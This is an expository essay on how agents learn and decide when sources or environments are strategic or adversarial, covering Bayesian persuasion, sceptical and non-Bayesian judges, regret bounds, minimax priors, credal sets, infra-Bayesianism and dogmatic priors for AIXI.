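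If buyers assumed the worst, every certified seller above grade 1 would disclose. But buyers would also assign a value of 1 to products from sellers who never had a certificate, though these are worth 5.5 on average. Scepticism makes sellers disclose if they can, but it harms sellers who can't and buyers who would have liked their products.

Disclosure can also fail because it is expensive. If every seller has a certificate but showing it costs as much as two grades of quality are worth, sellers of grades 1 to 4 will keep quiet and buyers will value their products at 2.5. Consulting more sources may not solve the problem. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) find conditions under which senders who face such costs reveal less when others reveal more. The receiver can then be worse off with more senders.

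Sometimes people keep quiet about good news. Harbaugh and To (2005) study senders who know that the receiver has information of her own. Among senders with good news, the weakest have the most to gain by announcing it, so an announcement can make a sender look bad. Harbaugh and To tested this by looking at when university teachers use "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabuses. A caller who assumed that everyone who omits a title lacks a doctorate would underrate some well-qualified teachers.

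Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's items. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst item shown. This is the right response, but the buyer can no longer learn everything. Suppose ten reviewers have tried a product, and each approves a good product 80 percent of the time and a mediocre one 50 percent of the time. The salesman shows three approvals. If he had picked those reviewers at random, the approvals would favour a good product by a likelihood ratio of about 4.1 to 1, or two bits. But a salesman who shows only approvals can find three for 94.5 percent of mediocre products and nearly all good ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.06 to 1, or 0.08 bits.

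### The prosecutor's investigation

A receiver who is sceptical of silence can force a sender to reveal what he knows, but the sender may be able to avoid learning anything inconvenient. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge thinks convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty are equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor decides whom to question and which tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

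If he ran a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30 percent of defendants. If he ran none, she would convict nobody. His best choice is an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is then exactly 50 percent likely to be guilty:

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = 0.5$$

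The judge convicts all 60 flagged defendants. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she settles ties in the prosecutor's favour. Without that assumption, he could flag very slightly fewer innocent people and do almost as well.)

She does this even though she knows how he designed the investigation and why. Her updating is also correct. Bayes' rule requires her probability of guilt to average 0.3 over all defendants, and it does, since she assigns 0.5 to 60 of them and 0 to the other 40. The prosecutor cannot change that average, but he chooses the spread of probabilities that suits him best. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, or 1.2 bits, which is just enough to raise the odds of guilt from 3:7 to even. More evidence against the flagged defendants would not get him any more convictions among them.

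The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 percent of cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. The prosecutor hasn't deceived her, since half of the people he flags really are guilty. But she gains nothing from an investigation that could have revealed the truth every time.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that forcing the prosecutor to disclose his results doesn't change the outcome, as long as his statements are verifiable and the judge knows which investigation he ran. They also show that no other way of communicating would give him more convictions, so this is the most he can gain from a judge who updates correctly. They point out that drug companies face similar rules, since they must submit the design of a trial before running it. A company can't easily hide a bad result under these rules, but it still chooses which trial to run.

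### A judge who starts out too sceptical

Suppose the judge deliberately uses a prior of 0.2, although 30 percent of defendants are guilty. Her odds of guilt start at 1 to 4, so she will convict only if a flag has a likelihood ratio of at least 4 to 1. If the prosecutor knows this, he will flag only a quarter of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, she convicts all 30 who are guilty and 17.5 who are innocent. Her accuracy rises from 70 percent to 82.5 percent.

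Her wrong prior even improves her predictions. With the accurate prior, she assigned a one-half probability of guilt to 60 of every 100 defendants and was certain about the rest, for an average log loss of 0.6 bits. With the sceptical prior, the average loss is 0.475 bits. She now thinks that only half of the flagged defendants are guilty, when 63 percent are, but her better evidence more than makes up for this mistake.

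A judge whose prior is too high gets worse evidence. If she uses 0.4, the prosecutor can flag two thirds of the innocent, and her accuracy falls to 53 percent. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) finds the same pattern in a model of a consultant advising a client who misunderstands how two parts of a problem are connected. The client loses if he overestimates how often both of them would prefer the same action, because he is then easier to persuade. He gains, at the consultant's expense, if he underestimates it. In the courtroom, the judge and the prosecutor prefer the same verdict only when the defendant is guilty. (For the general problem of persuading someone with a different prior, Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, give the example of a pharmaceutical company choosing its first animal tests.)

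The benefit disappears if the source of the evidence does not respond to the judge's prior. Suppose the prosecutor is replaced by a witness who accuses 90 percent of guilty defendants and 30 percent of innocent ones, whatever the judge thinks. An accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. With the accurate prior of 0.3, it raises the probability of guilt to 56 percent, so the judge convicts. Out of 100 defendants, she is right about the 27 guilty people the witness accuses and the 49 innocent people he doesn't, for an accuracy of 76 percent. With a prior of 0.2, an accusation raises the probability only to 43 percent, so she acquits everyone and her accuracy is 70 percent.

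The table compares several priors, when 30 percent of defendants are in fact guilty.

| Judge's prior | Innocent people the prosecutor flags | Convictions he wins | Accuracy with the prosecutor | Accuracy with the witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 67% | 77% | 53% | 76% |
| 0.30 | 43% | 60% | 70% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 53% | 77% | 76% |
| 0.20 | 25% | 47.5% | 82.5% | 70% |
| 0.10 | 11% | 38% | 92% | 70% |

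The judge can lower her prior to 0.25 without losing anything. The witness's accusation then brings her to exactly one half, so she still convicts, and she gets a better investigation out of the prosecutor. With any lower prior, the accusation would leave her below one half, and the witness's testimony would be of no use to her.

If the judge can't tell the two kinds of source apart, her choice between a prior of 0.3 and one of 0.2 depends on how common each kind of source is. The lower prior gains her 12.5 percentage points with a prosecutor who adapts and loses her 6 with a witness who doesn't. The lower prior is therefore better if more than about a third of her cases come from prosecutors who adapt.

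Additional honest evidence reduces the loss in learning. The change from 0.3 to 0.2 takes away about 0.8 bits, and the witness provides 1.6. If a second, independent witness is equally reliable, two accusations have a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, which is enough for both judges to convict. Both acquit when the witnesses disagree, so they reach the same verdict in every case and are right 88 percent of the time.

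Against the prosecutor alone, the judge needs to know how accurate an investigation he can run before she decides how far to lower her prior. Lowering it makes her more accurate only while he can still persuade her. At 0.01 her accuracy would be 99.3 percent, but he would have to run an almost perfect investigation. Suppose that the best one available flags 5 percent of the innocent. With a prior of 1/21, or odds of 1 to 20, she would receive that investigation and be right 96.5 percent of the time. With any lower prior, he could not persuade her, and her accuracy would drop to 70 percent.

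She also doesn't have to hold a false belief. She could keep her prior at 0.3 and announce that she will convict on the prosecutor's investigation only if it flags at most a quarter of the innocent. She could then treat witnesses normally, getting 82.5 percent accuracy with the prosecutor and 76 percent with the witness. But she would have to tell the two sources apart and keep to her rule even when it conflicted with her beliefs. If the prosecutor flagged 30 percent of the innocent anyway, she would have to acquit flagged defendants whom she believed to be 59 percent likely to be guilty. With the sceptical prior, she would not be tempted to convict them, because she would believe that they were probably innocent.

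### Judges who update incorrectly

Scepticism can also come from the way a judge updates. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, study a receiver who moves only part of the way from her prior to the probability that Bayes' rule recommends. One of their examples is a merchant who partly discounts an online marketplace's fraud warnings. If she moves a fraction α of the way, the judge with a prior of 0.3 will convict only when the correct probability of guilt is at least

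$$0.3 + \frac{0.5 - 0.3}{\alpha}$$

A judge who moves only half of the way from her prior to the correct probability therefore convicts only if the correct probability is at least 70 percent. The prosecutor can then flag only about 18 percent of the innocent, and the judge reaches the right verdict 87 percent of the time. But an honest witness's accusation, which should bring her to 56 percent, brings her only to 43 percent, so she acquits despite it. If α, the fraction of the way she moves, is below 2/7, even certain proof of guilt leaves her below one half, and she acquits everyone.

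Other mistakes help the prosecutor. Suppose the judge neglects base rates, giving her prior too little weight when she updates. If she takes the square root of her prior odds before multiplying by the likelihood ratio, her odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43, become 0.65. The prosecutor can then flag 65 percent of the innocent, and the judge's accuracy is only 54 percent. She would do better to acquit everyone without hearing the evidence. This can't happen to a judge who updates correctly, because on average evidence never makes her decisions worse. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2022) extend Kamenica and Gentzkow's method to a large class of updating mistakes and use it to study when persuasion harms the receiver.

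A prosecutor can sometimes exploit such mistakes further by presenting his case in stages. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, note that this never helps against someone who follows Bayes' rule, but find several settings in which it helps against people who don't. For example, he could begin with a report that contains no evidence. A correct judge would keep her probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge who neglects base rates would take the square root of her odds, moving them from 0.43 to 0.65. When the real investigation arrives, she does it again, which raises her odds to 0.81 and lets the prosecutor flag 81 percent of the innocent.

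The same trick would backfire on a judge who gives her prior too much weight. If she squares her prior odds each time she updates, the prosecutor can flag 18 percent of the innocent by presenting everything at once, but only about 3 percent if he submits an empty report first. A judge who tends to neglect base rates would do better to wait until all the evidence is in and update once from her original prior.

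To choose between these approaches, the prosecutor has to know what mistake the judge makes. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) assumes that the sender knows how the receiver updates. Pan and colleagues drop this assumption. Their sender meets the same receiver repeatedly and has to work out α solely from what she does after each report.

The prosecutor can do this with little loss because one of his two possible errors is much worse than the other. If he flags slightly fewer innocent people than he could, he loses a few convictions, but if he flags slightly too many, the judge stops trusting the flag and he loses them all. In Pan and colleagues' method, he therefore starts with a very informative investigation and makes it less informative in small steps until the judge refuses to convict. He then returns to the last level that worked and continues with much smaller steps.

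With this method, the sender's regret over T cases, compared with a sender who knew α from the start, grows only in proportion to log log T. Pan and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate. In base 2, log log T is about 4.3 for a million cases and 5.3 for a trillion. While the sender is learning, he gives the judge better evidence than he otherwise would, but if her bias never changes, her advantage soon becomes very small.

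Keeping a prior secret is therefore a weak defence against someone the agent meets often. The sceptical judge also has no reason to hide her prior, because the prosecutor will run the better investigation only if he knows she demands it.

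## Environments that choose the worst case

The prosecutor decides how to investigate, but he can't change who is guilty. Some opponents also control what happens next. Suppose an agent predicts whether the next digit will be zero or one, and a machine then prints the other digit. The agent is wrong every time, whatever its prior and whatever it learns. As long as its prediction depends only on its prior and the digits so far, the machine can compute that prediction before printing by running a copy of the agent's method.

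Putnam's recipe also works against an agent that states probabilities instead of naming digits. He devised it as an argument against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formal logic of induction. According to Sterkenburg, Putnam required a universal prediction method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. No method can do both, because the recipe uses any computable predictor to construct a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. Sterkenburg presents the universal prior as an attempt to escape this conflict by relaxing the computability requirement, and argues that a more general version of Putnam's argument defeats this attempt.

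A more modest aim would be to predict all reasonably simple sequences. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg asks whether an elegant computable method could do even that. This is difficult because the program that prints the opposite of each predicted digit consists of only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions. A predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to a million bits must therefore be almost a million bits long itself. If it were any shorter, the sequence printed by that program would be one of those it has to learn, and it would get every digit wrong.

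### Keeping up with the best hypothesis

No prior can promise few errors against such a machine, but Sterkenburg's regret bound still limits how far the agent falls behind its own hypotheses. The proof takes two lines. Suppose the agent predicts with a weighted mixture ξ, in which one hypothesis μ has prior weight w. For any sequence of digits x,

$$\xi(x) \ge w\,\mu(x)$$

$$-\ln \xi(x) \le -\ln \mu(x) + \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

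The first line holds because the mixture's probability for x is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is wμ(x). Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives the second line. The negative logarithm of a sequence's probability is the total log loss on its digits, so the agent's total loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most ln(1/w).

With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The agent's regret relative to a hypothesis with a weight of 1/1,000 is at most 6.9 nats, however long the sequence. For a weight of 1/1,000,000, the limit is 13.8. If the hypothesis predicts every digit correctly and with certainty, it has no loss, so the agent's regret equals its total loss. The agent loses at least 0.69 nats whenever it gives the actual digit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 9 times in the first case and 19 in the second.

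Over 10,000 digits, Putnam's opponent makes the agent lose at least 6,931 nats. Every hypothesis with a weight of at least 1/1,000 must then have a loss of at least 6,924 nats. The agent's loss stays close to that of its best hypothesis only because the opponent has made all of the hypotheses predict badly.

### Why it helps to be unpredictable

The guarantee is weaker if the agent has to name a digit and is scored only right or wrong. For example, an agent could have two hypotheses, "always zero" and "always one", and face a machine that always prints the opposite of the digit the agent names. After 10,000 digits, the agent has been wrong 10,000 times, while the better hypothesis has been wrong at most 5,000 times. A probability of one half would have incurred little loss, but the agent had to turn that probability into a definite answer, which the machine could predict.

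Tossing a fair coin for each answer would cut the expected number of errors to 5,000, provided the machine has no access to the coin's result. Randomizing also works for any list of N hypotheses, called experts in the literature on this problem. Each expert starts with a weight of 1. Each time an expert errs, the agent multiplies that expert's weight by $e^{-\eta}$, where η is a small number. For each prediction, the agent picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and gives that expert's answer.

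To see why this works, follow the logarithm of the total weight. It starts at ln N. If experts holding a share p of the weight are wrong in some round, then p is also the agent's chance of being wrong, and a standard inequality shows that the logarithm falls by at least ηp − η²/8. After T rounds, the total weight is still at least that of the best expert, which has made L* errors. If L is the agent's expected number of errors, then

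$$-\eta L^{*} \le \ln N - \eta L + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}$$

$$L - L^{*} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the right-hand side as small as possible, and the bound on expected regret becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the agent should expect at most about 152 more errors than the best expert makes, and each error reduces an expert's weight by about 6 percent. If the best expert makes 2,000 errors, the agent should expect at most about 2,152. Starting with a million experts instead of 100 raises the bound only to 263 extra errors, so the agent can consider a great many hypotheses.

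### Opponents the bounds leave out

An opponent who sees the random draw before he picks the digit can make the agent wrong every time, just as he could if it had not randomised. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa distinguish a mind-reader who knows only the agent's probabilities from one who also sees its random number generator. They warn against assuming that the agent has a source of randomness hidden from the rest of the world, since its generator might be insecure, biased or missing.

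The bound on errors can also be misleading if the opponent reacts to what the agent does. In one example, an agent and its neighbour decide each day whether to help each other. Each earns 3 if both help and 1 if neither does. If only one helps, the helper earns 0 and the other earns 5. The neighbour helps on the first day, and after that only if the agent helped the day before. Over 10,000 days, an agent that never helps earns 10,004, while one that always helps would have earned 30,000. But regret is calculated from what the neighbour actually did, which was to help only on the first day. Against those actions, always helping would have earned 3, so the agent that never helps has no regret.

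The experts bound also assumes that the agent finds out after each round how every expert would have done. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) points out that if the agent sees only the result of its own choice, the regret grows with the square root of the number of policies instead of the square root of that number's logarithm. For a million policies, the factor is 1,000 instead of 3.7. Because the bound counts every error equally, it doesn't protect against an opponent who waits for the round in which a mistake would ruin the agent or prevent it from learning any more.

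### The least favourable prior

The statistician Abraham Wald treated estimation as a game against nature. Nature picks the state of the world, the statistician picks a rule for using the data, and nature gains whatever the statistician loses. A cautious statistician wants the minimax rule, the one whose worst expected loss is smallest. In many such games, this rule is also the best response to the least favourable prior, which is the prior that makes the best response's expected loss as high as possible. For an agent guessing digits, the least favourable prior gives zero and one equal chances in every round.

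In less symmetrical games, the least favourable prior is harder to find. For example, an opponent chooses a coin, shows the agent 100 flips, and asks for the probability of heads. The agent's loss is the square of its error. If the agent answers with the fraction of flips that landed heads, its expected loss is θ(1 − θ)/100, where θ is the true probability of heads. This loss is highest for a fair coin, at 0.0025, so an opponent who knows the agent's method would choose a fair coin.

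Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, derives the minimax rule for this problem. It uses a prior called Beta(√n/2, √n/2), where n is the number of flips. For 100 flips this is Beta(5,5), which has the same effect as adding five imaginary heads and five imaginary tails to the data. If the agent sees X heads, it answers (X + 5)/110. The expected squared error combines the random variation in X with the pull of the imaginary flips towards one half:

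$$\frac{100\,\theta(1-\theta) + (5-10\theta)^2}{110^2} = \frac{25}{12{,}100} \approx 0.00207$$

The terms containing θ cancel, so the error is the same for every coin. Knowing the prior exactly therefore does not help the opponent choose one.

This protection makes the agent less accurate on most coins. The last column of the table gives the number of flips the plain frequency would need to do at least as well as Beta(5,5) does with 100 flips.

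| True probability of heads | Error with Beta(5,5) | Error of the plain frequency | Flips the plain frequency needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00207 | 0.0025 | 121 |
| 0.3 | 0.00207 | 0.0021 | 102 |
| 0.1 | 0.00207 | 0.0009 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 0.00207 | 0.0001 | 5 |

With 100 flips, the cautious prior, Beta(5,5), reduces error as much as 21 extra flips would if an opponent chooses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads one time in ten, using that prior increases error as much as discarding 56 of the 100 flips would. The prior gives a lower error than the plain frequency only when the true probability of heads is between about 0.29 and 0.71. The trade-off is worse with 10,000 flips, because the minimax rule lowers the worst-case error by only 2 percent, and its error for the coin that lands heads one time in ten is 2.7 times that of the plain frequency.

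The least favourable prior also depends on how many flips the agent expects to see. An opponent who stops after four flips can exploit an agent that prepared for 100. If the coin always lands tails, the agent estimates the chance of heads at 5/14, for a squared error of 0.128. An agent that expected four flips would have used Beta(1,1), with an expected squared error of 0.028 for any coin.

### Sets of probabilities

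The least favourable prior commits the agent to a single probability distribution, even when the agent has little reason to believe it. The agent can instead use a credal set, which contains every distribution it considers admissible, and judge each act by its lowest expected value over the set. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it follows this rule.

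The earlier bet pays 11 on tails and costs 10 on heads, and the person offering it knows that the coin lands heads three times in four. An agent that thinks the coin is fair will accept. If its credal set instead contains every probability of tails from 0.25 to 0.75, the lowest expected value is 0.25 × 11 − 0.75 × 10 = −4.75, so it refuses. It would also refuse the same bet on heads, and would risk 10 on either side only for a prize of more than 30. The gap between the prices at which it would buy and sell a ticket for the bet resembles a dealer's spread, but reflects the agent's own ignorance rather than what customers know. The agent also refuses when fair-minded people offer it a chance to win 20 at the risk of losing 10.

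The choice of set also affects how fast the agent learns. If the set contains every Beta prior, the estimates still range from nearly 0 to nearly 1 after 60 heads in 100 flips, because some of those priors amount to billions of imaginary flips. If the set contains only priors that amount to ten imaginary flips, split in any way between heads and tails, the estimates range from 0.55 to 0.64. The width of this range is 10/(n + 10) after n flips, so the agent becomes less cautious as honest evidence accumulates.

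### Evidence that makes an agent know less

Evidence can also widen an agent's range of probabilities, an effect called dilation. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, use an example from the statistician Peter Walley. A fair coin is tossed twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way, so the two results might always match or always differ. Before the first toss, the agent knows that the second has a 50 percent chance of heads. After it sees the first toss land heads, the chance of heads on the second could be anything from 0 to 1, and the same is true if it sees tails.

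An opponent can profit from this without lying. He offers the agent a bet that pays 11 if the second toss lands heads and costs 10 if it lands tails. The bet has an expected value of 0.5 under every distribution in the set, so the agent accepts. The opponent then shows the agent the first toss. In the worst case the second toss is now certain to land tails, so the agent values its bet at −10 and pays him 9 to cancel it. This happens whichever way the first toss lands, so the agent is certain to lose 9. An agent that anticipates this should refuse to look at the first toss, even though the information is free and true.

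Grünwald and Halpern trace such reversals to confusion about which game the agent is playing. To adapt one of their examples, suppose it rains on two days in three. Each morning a stranger shows the agent a red or a blue card, and the agent doesn't know how the cards relate to the weather. If it ignores them and always predicts rain, it is wrong one time in three. If it conditions every distribution in its set on the card's color, the chance of rain could be anything, so it guards against the worst case by tossing a coin and is wrong half the time.

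If the opponent had to settle the connection between cards and weather before the card appeared, the agent should ignore the card, because it would rain on two days in three under any connection he chose. But suppose he can choose after seeing the card. When it is red, he picks a connection under which red cards appear only on dry days, and when it is blue, he does the same for blue cards. Each connection is consistent with rain on two days in three, yet every day turns out dry. An agent that always predicts rain is then always wrong, and tossing a coin is the best it can do.

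So the right way to update depends on what the opponent knows when he moves. If the credal set is rectangular, the same decisions are optimal in both games, and updating on the card is optimal no matter when the opponent moves. A set is rectangular if combining the chances of red and blue from one distribution in the set with the chance of rain given each colour from others always produces a distribution in the set. An agent could add distributions to its set until it is rectangular, but in the rain example it would have to add every possible distribution, and so give up its knowledge that it rains on two days in three.

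### Infra-Bayesianism

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy described a paradox much like the game with the machine. Nobody can tell a person what they will do, because they might hear the prediction and do the opposite. She also gave a computational reason: an agent has to run all of its hypotheses, so none of them can be as complex as the agent. If the environment contains the agent, or an opponent at least as complex, no hypothesis can describe it completely.

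Kosoy's response is infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor. It allows hypotheses to describe only part of the environment. One of their examples is "every other bit is a 0". This hypothesis is a credal set containing every distribution in which the statement is true, and it does not constrain the remaining digits. If the game's machine chooses those digits without access to the agent's random draws, the agent can expect to get 7,500 out of 10,000 right. It does this by naming zero for the predictable digits and tossing a coin for the others, even though it has no model of the machine.

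The agent can still have a prior over such hypotheses and average across them in the ordinary way. It assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe each member of a set as a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b. It gives a plan with payoff f the value

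$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f] + b$$

and the agent goes by the lowest value in the set. When evidence rules out some possibilities, the agent adds what it expected to gain from them to b instead of forgetting them.

This bookkeeping prevents the two-coin trick. If the first toss lands heads and the opponent offers to cancel the bet for 9, the agent still counts what it would have gained by keeping the bet after tails, weighted by the one-half chance of tails.

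| How the tosses are related | From the tails branch | Total if it keeps the bet | Total if it cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always match | −5 | −5 + 5.5 = 0.5 | −5 − 4.5 = −9.5 |
| Always differ | 5.5 | 5.5 − 5 = 0.5 | 5.5 − 4.5 = 1 |
| Worst case | | 0.5 | −9.5 |

The agent keeps the bet, as it would have planned to do before the first toss. But it has to know what it stands to gain or lose to calculate the offsets, so two agents with the same credal set can see the same coin and update differently because they hold different bets. A stake penalty also makes beliefs depend on the stakes, but through the prior rather than through updating.

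The calculation also assumes that the opponent chose how the tosses are related before the first one. Diffractor and Vanessa call the opponent who picks the worst case Murphy. He chooses an environment after seeing the agent's whole policy but before play begins. If a real opponent could fix the second toss after seeing the first, an agent that kept the bet would lose 10 every time. To guard against such an opponent, the agent needs a hypothesis that allows for this. The bet would then have a worst-case value of −10 from the start, so the agent would never accept it.

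Because Murphy sees the policy, the theory can also represent predictors such as the one in Newcomb's problem. Each environment contains a fixed forecast of the agent's policy, and the agent receives an infinite reward if it ever deviates from that forecast. Murphy picks the environment that is worst for the agent, so he always picks one with a correct forecast. Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent that chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. It also had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents in an environment where some of the uncertainty had no probabilities attached. Their program handles only decisions with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over from one decision to the next.

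### Learning while the opponent keeps choosing

An agent that assumes the worst within its hypotheses still has to learn which of them are true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study how quickly it can do so. In each round the agent acts, sees an outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis assigns every action a convex set of distributions, meaning one that contains all mixtures of its members. An opponent can pick any distribution from the true hypothesis's set and can base the choice on everything that has happened so far.

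Appel and Kosoy measure regret against what the agent could have guaranteed itself if it had known the true hypothesis. If V is the highest worst-case expected reward of any action, the regret after T rounds is

$$T\,V - \text{expected total reward}$$

This is a lower standard than matching the best action in hindsight. One reason for choosing it was that, in some environments where the agent takes several steps per round, regret against the best action must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

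Under the lower standard, an agent can have no regret even if it never learns that its environment is easy. Suppose a courier delivers one parcel a day and earns 1 if it arrives on time. Under the true hypothesis, parcels arrive on time 70 to 90 percent of the time by the toll road and 20 to 100 percent of the time by the mountain road, so the courier can guarantee an average of 0.7 a day. If the mountain road is clear for 10,000 days, a courier who always takes the toll road may earn only 7,000 instead of 10,000 and still have no regret.

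But several hypotheses can be true at once. "The mountain road is always clear" also fits those 10,000 days, and it guarantees 1 a day. Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis in its class will earn, on average, about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. So the courier learns to take the mountain road if its class includes this hypothesis. An agent therefore needs favourable hypotheses as well as cautious ones to do well when nobody is working against it.

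Appel and Kosoy estimate the outcome of each action using a method that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts contradict it. One more bettor, a pessimist, makes money if the market forecasts more reward than the agent receives. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens, so no bettor can profit indefinitely. Their starting wealth serves as the prior. The pessimist gets almost half, and the hypotheses' bettors share nearly all of the rest equally. The bound on the market's inaccuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, much as it does for ordinary Bayesian updating.

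Accurate forecasts are not enough for low regret if the agent can tell hypotheses apart only by taking actions that incur losses. Appel and Kosoy define a coefficient that measures how much the agent can lose while its actions reveal almost nothing about which hypothesis is true. If this loss shrinks too slowly as the hypotheses become harder to distinguish, no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than T raised to some fixed exponent below 1.

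They prove that regret can grow roughly in proportion to √T in two cases. One is the robust linear bandit, in which the hypotheses form part of a space with Z dimensions and impose linear constraints on the outcomes. Their bound grows in proportion to Z, where Kosoy's earlier bound grew with Z². In the other case, each round is an episode of H steps through S possible situations, with A actions available in each. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is then at most in proportion to

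$$\sqrt{H^2 S^3 A\,T}$$

The best earlier bound grew with T to the power 2/3. The new bound depends more heavily on S, so it can take many episodes to become the smaller of the two. With ten situations and two actions, this takes about 20 million episodes, assuming both bounds use the same reward scale and ignoring constants and logarithms.

These guarantees require at least one hypothesis on the list to be true, though that hypothesis can leave most of the environment undescribed. The bound for episodes also assumes that the opponent can keep the expected reward for the rest of an episode at 1 or less. For linear bandits, the bound gets worse if a constraint barely touches the edge of the set of possible outcomes, because a small error in learning the constraint can then greatly change the worst case.

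Appel and Kosoy also do not address how much computation their algorithms need. Kosoy and Pathak study that problem for a linear case in which the actions and outcomes are points inside balls. The simpler of their two methods repeats an action many times, averages the outcomes to reduce noise, and widens its estimate of what the opponent can do whenever the average falls outside it. An opponent can hide options by never using them, but unused options do not harm the agent. This method's regret grows as T^(2/3). A better method reduces regret to about √T with only polynomial computation, and no learner can improve on √T apart from logarithmic factors. But Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so a strategy that would protect the agent may exist but take too long to compute.

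## Hostile hypotheses within the universal prior

Even an agent that distrusts everyone around it has to trust the weights it gives its own hypotheses. In the universal prior, those weights depend on a programming language, so whoever chooses the language can bias the agent. Even if nobody chose the language to bias the agent, some of the programs that serve as hypotheses may describe worlds whose inhabitants want to influence its predictions.

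### A language that forbids experiments

Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of programming language for the universal prior can stop an agent from ever trying anything new. For any computable policy, they add one extra world to the prior. This world looks exactly like what the agent would otherwise expect while it follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. They call the result a dogmatic prior, because the agent conforms to an arbitrary ideology to avoid this "hell".

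Suppose a farmer has always planted beans, which earn him 0.4 a year on a scale from 0 to 1. Wheat would earn him 0.9. But he gives odds of 10 to 1 that his land is cursed, and that nothing will ever grow on it again if he plants anything except beans. By his own estimate, switching to wheat is worth at most

$$\frac{10}{11}\times 0 + \frac{1}{11}\times 1 \approx 0.09$$

a year, so he plants beans.

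Cursed land and ordinary land yield the same beans, so a bean harvest has a likelihood ratio of 1. After fifty harvests, the farmer still gives odds of 10 to 1 that the land is cursed. A single crop of wheat would prove him wrong, but he expects it to ruin him. His forecasts don't reveal the problem either, because he predicts bean harvests exactly as well as a neighbour who has never heard of the curse.

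Someone who knows about the dogma can exploit it. The farmer won't give up beans until they earn him less than about 0.09 a year, so a merchant who is the only seller of bean seed can raise the price until the farmer keeps 0.1, taking three quarters of what the farm earns.

In Leike and Hutter's theorem, the agent keeps following the dogma as long as it expects to earn more than a threshold ε, which can be arbitrarily small. The extra world needs 1/ε times the combined weight of all the others. In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward for each digit it predicts correctly, but its dogma gets only every third digit right. The agent will keep following the dogma, although tossing a coin would get about half the digits right.

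In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike extends the result to agents whose hypotheses don't include the extra world. He pairs every environment with a copy that behaves identically until the agent deviates and then gives no reward, and he gives the copy much more weight than the original. The farmer would then have a cursed version of every theory about his soil, so learning more about the soil would not weaken his belief in the curse.

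### Why evidence doesn't undo the choice of language

A bad language sets back an agent that only makes predictions, but only temporarily. If an interpreter for a second language takes 100 bits to write in the first, every program in the second has a counterpart in the first that is at most 100 bits longer. An agent using the first language therefore needs at most about 100 extra bits of evidence for any hypothesis. Leike and Hutter show that no similar guarantee holds for AIXI, because it also acts. The farmer needs only 3.3 bits of evidence to bring the curse down to even odds, but he never gets it because of how he behaves.

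Banning unnatural languages would help, but nobody has a good test for them. One could require that translation to and from some reference language take few bits, but the dogmatic language does rather well on this test. With a threshold of 1/1,000, running ordinary programs in it takes only about ten extra bits. Translation in the other direction requires a description of the dogma, which is short if the dogma is "do nothing". The test also requires a natural reference language to begin with. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to find one. He let languages simulate one another at random, with short translations more likely than long ones, and looked for the proportions in which they would settle, but no such stable proportions exist.

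There is also no neutral way to grade the resulting agents. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum if the measure's prior uses a different language. They also show that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum under some choice of language.

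Neth argues that defenders of the universal prior can't use both of their standard replies for an agent that only predicts. One reply is that although the prior depends on a language, priors from different languages converge as data accumulate. The other is that although the prior is uncomputable, a computer can approximate it. But the priors converge because each gives some weight to everything the others give weight to, and computable approximations need not have this property.

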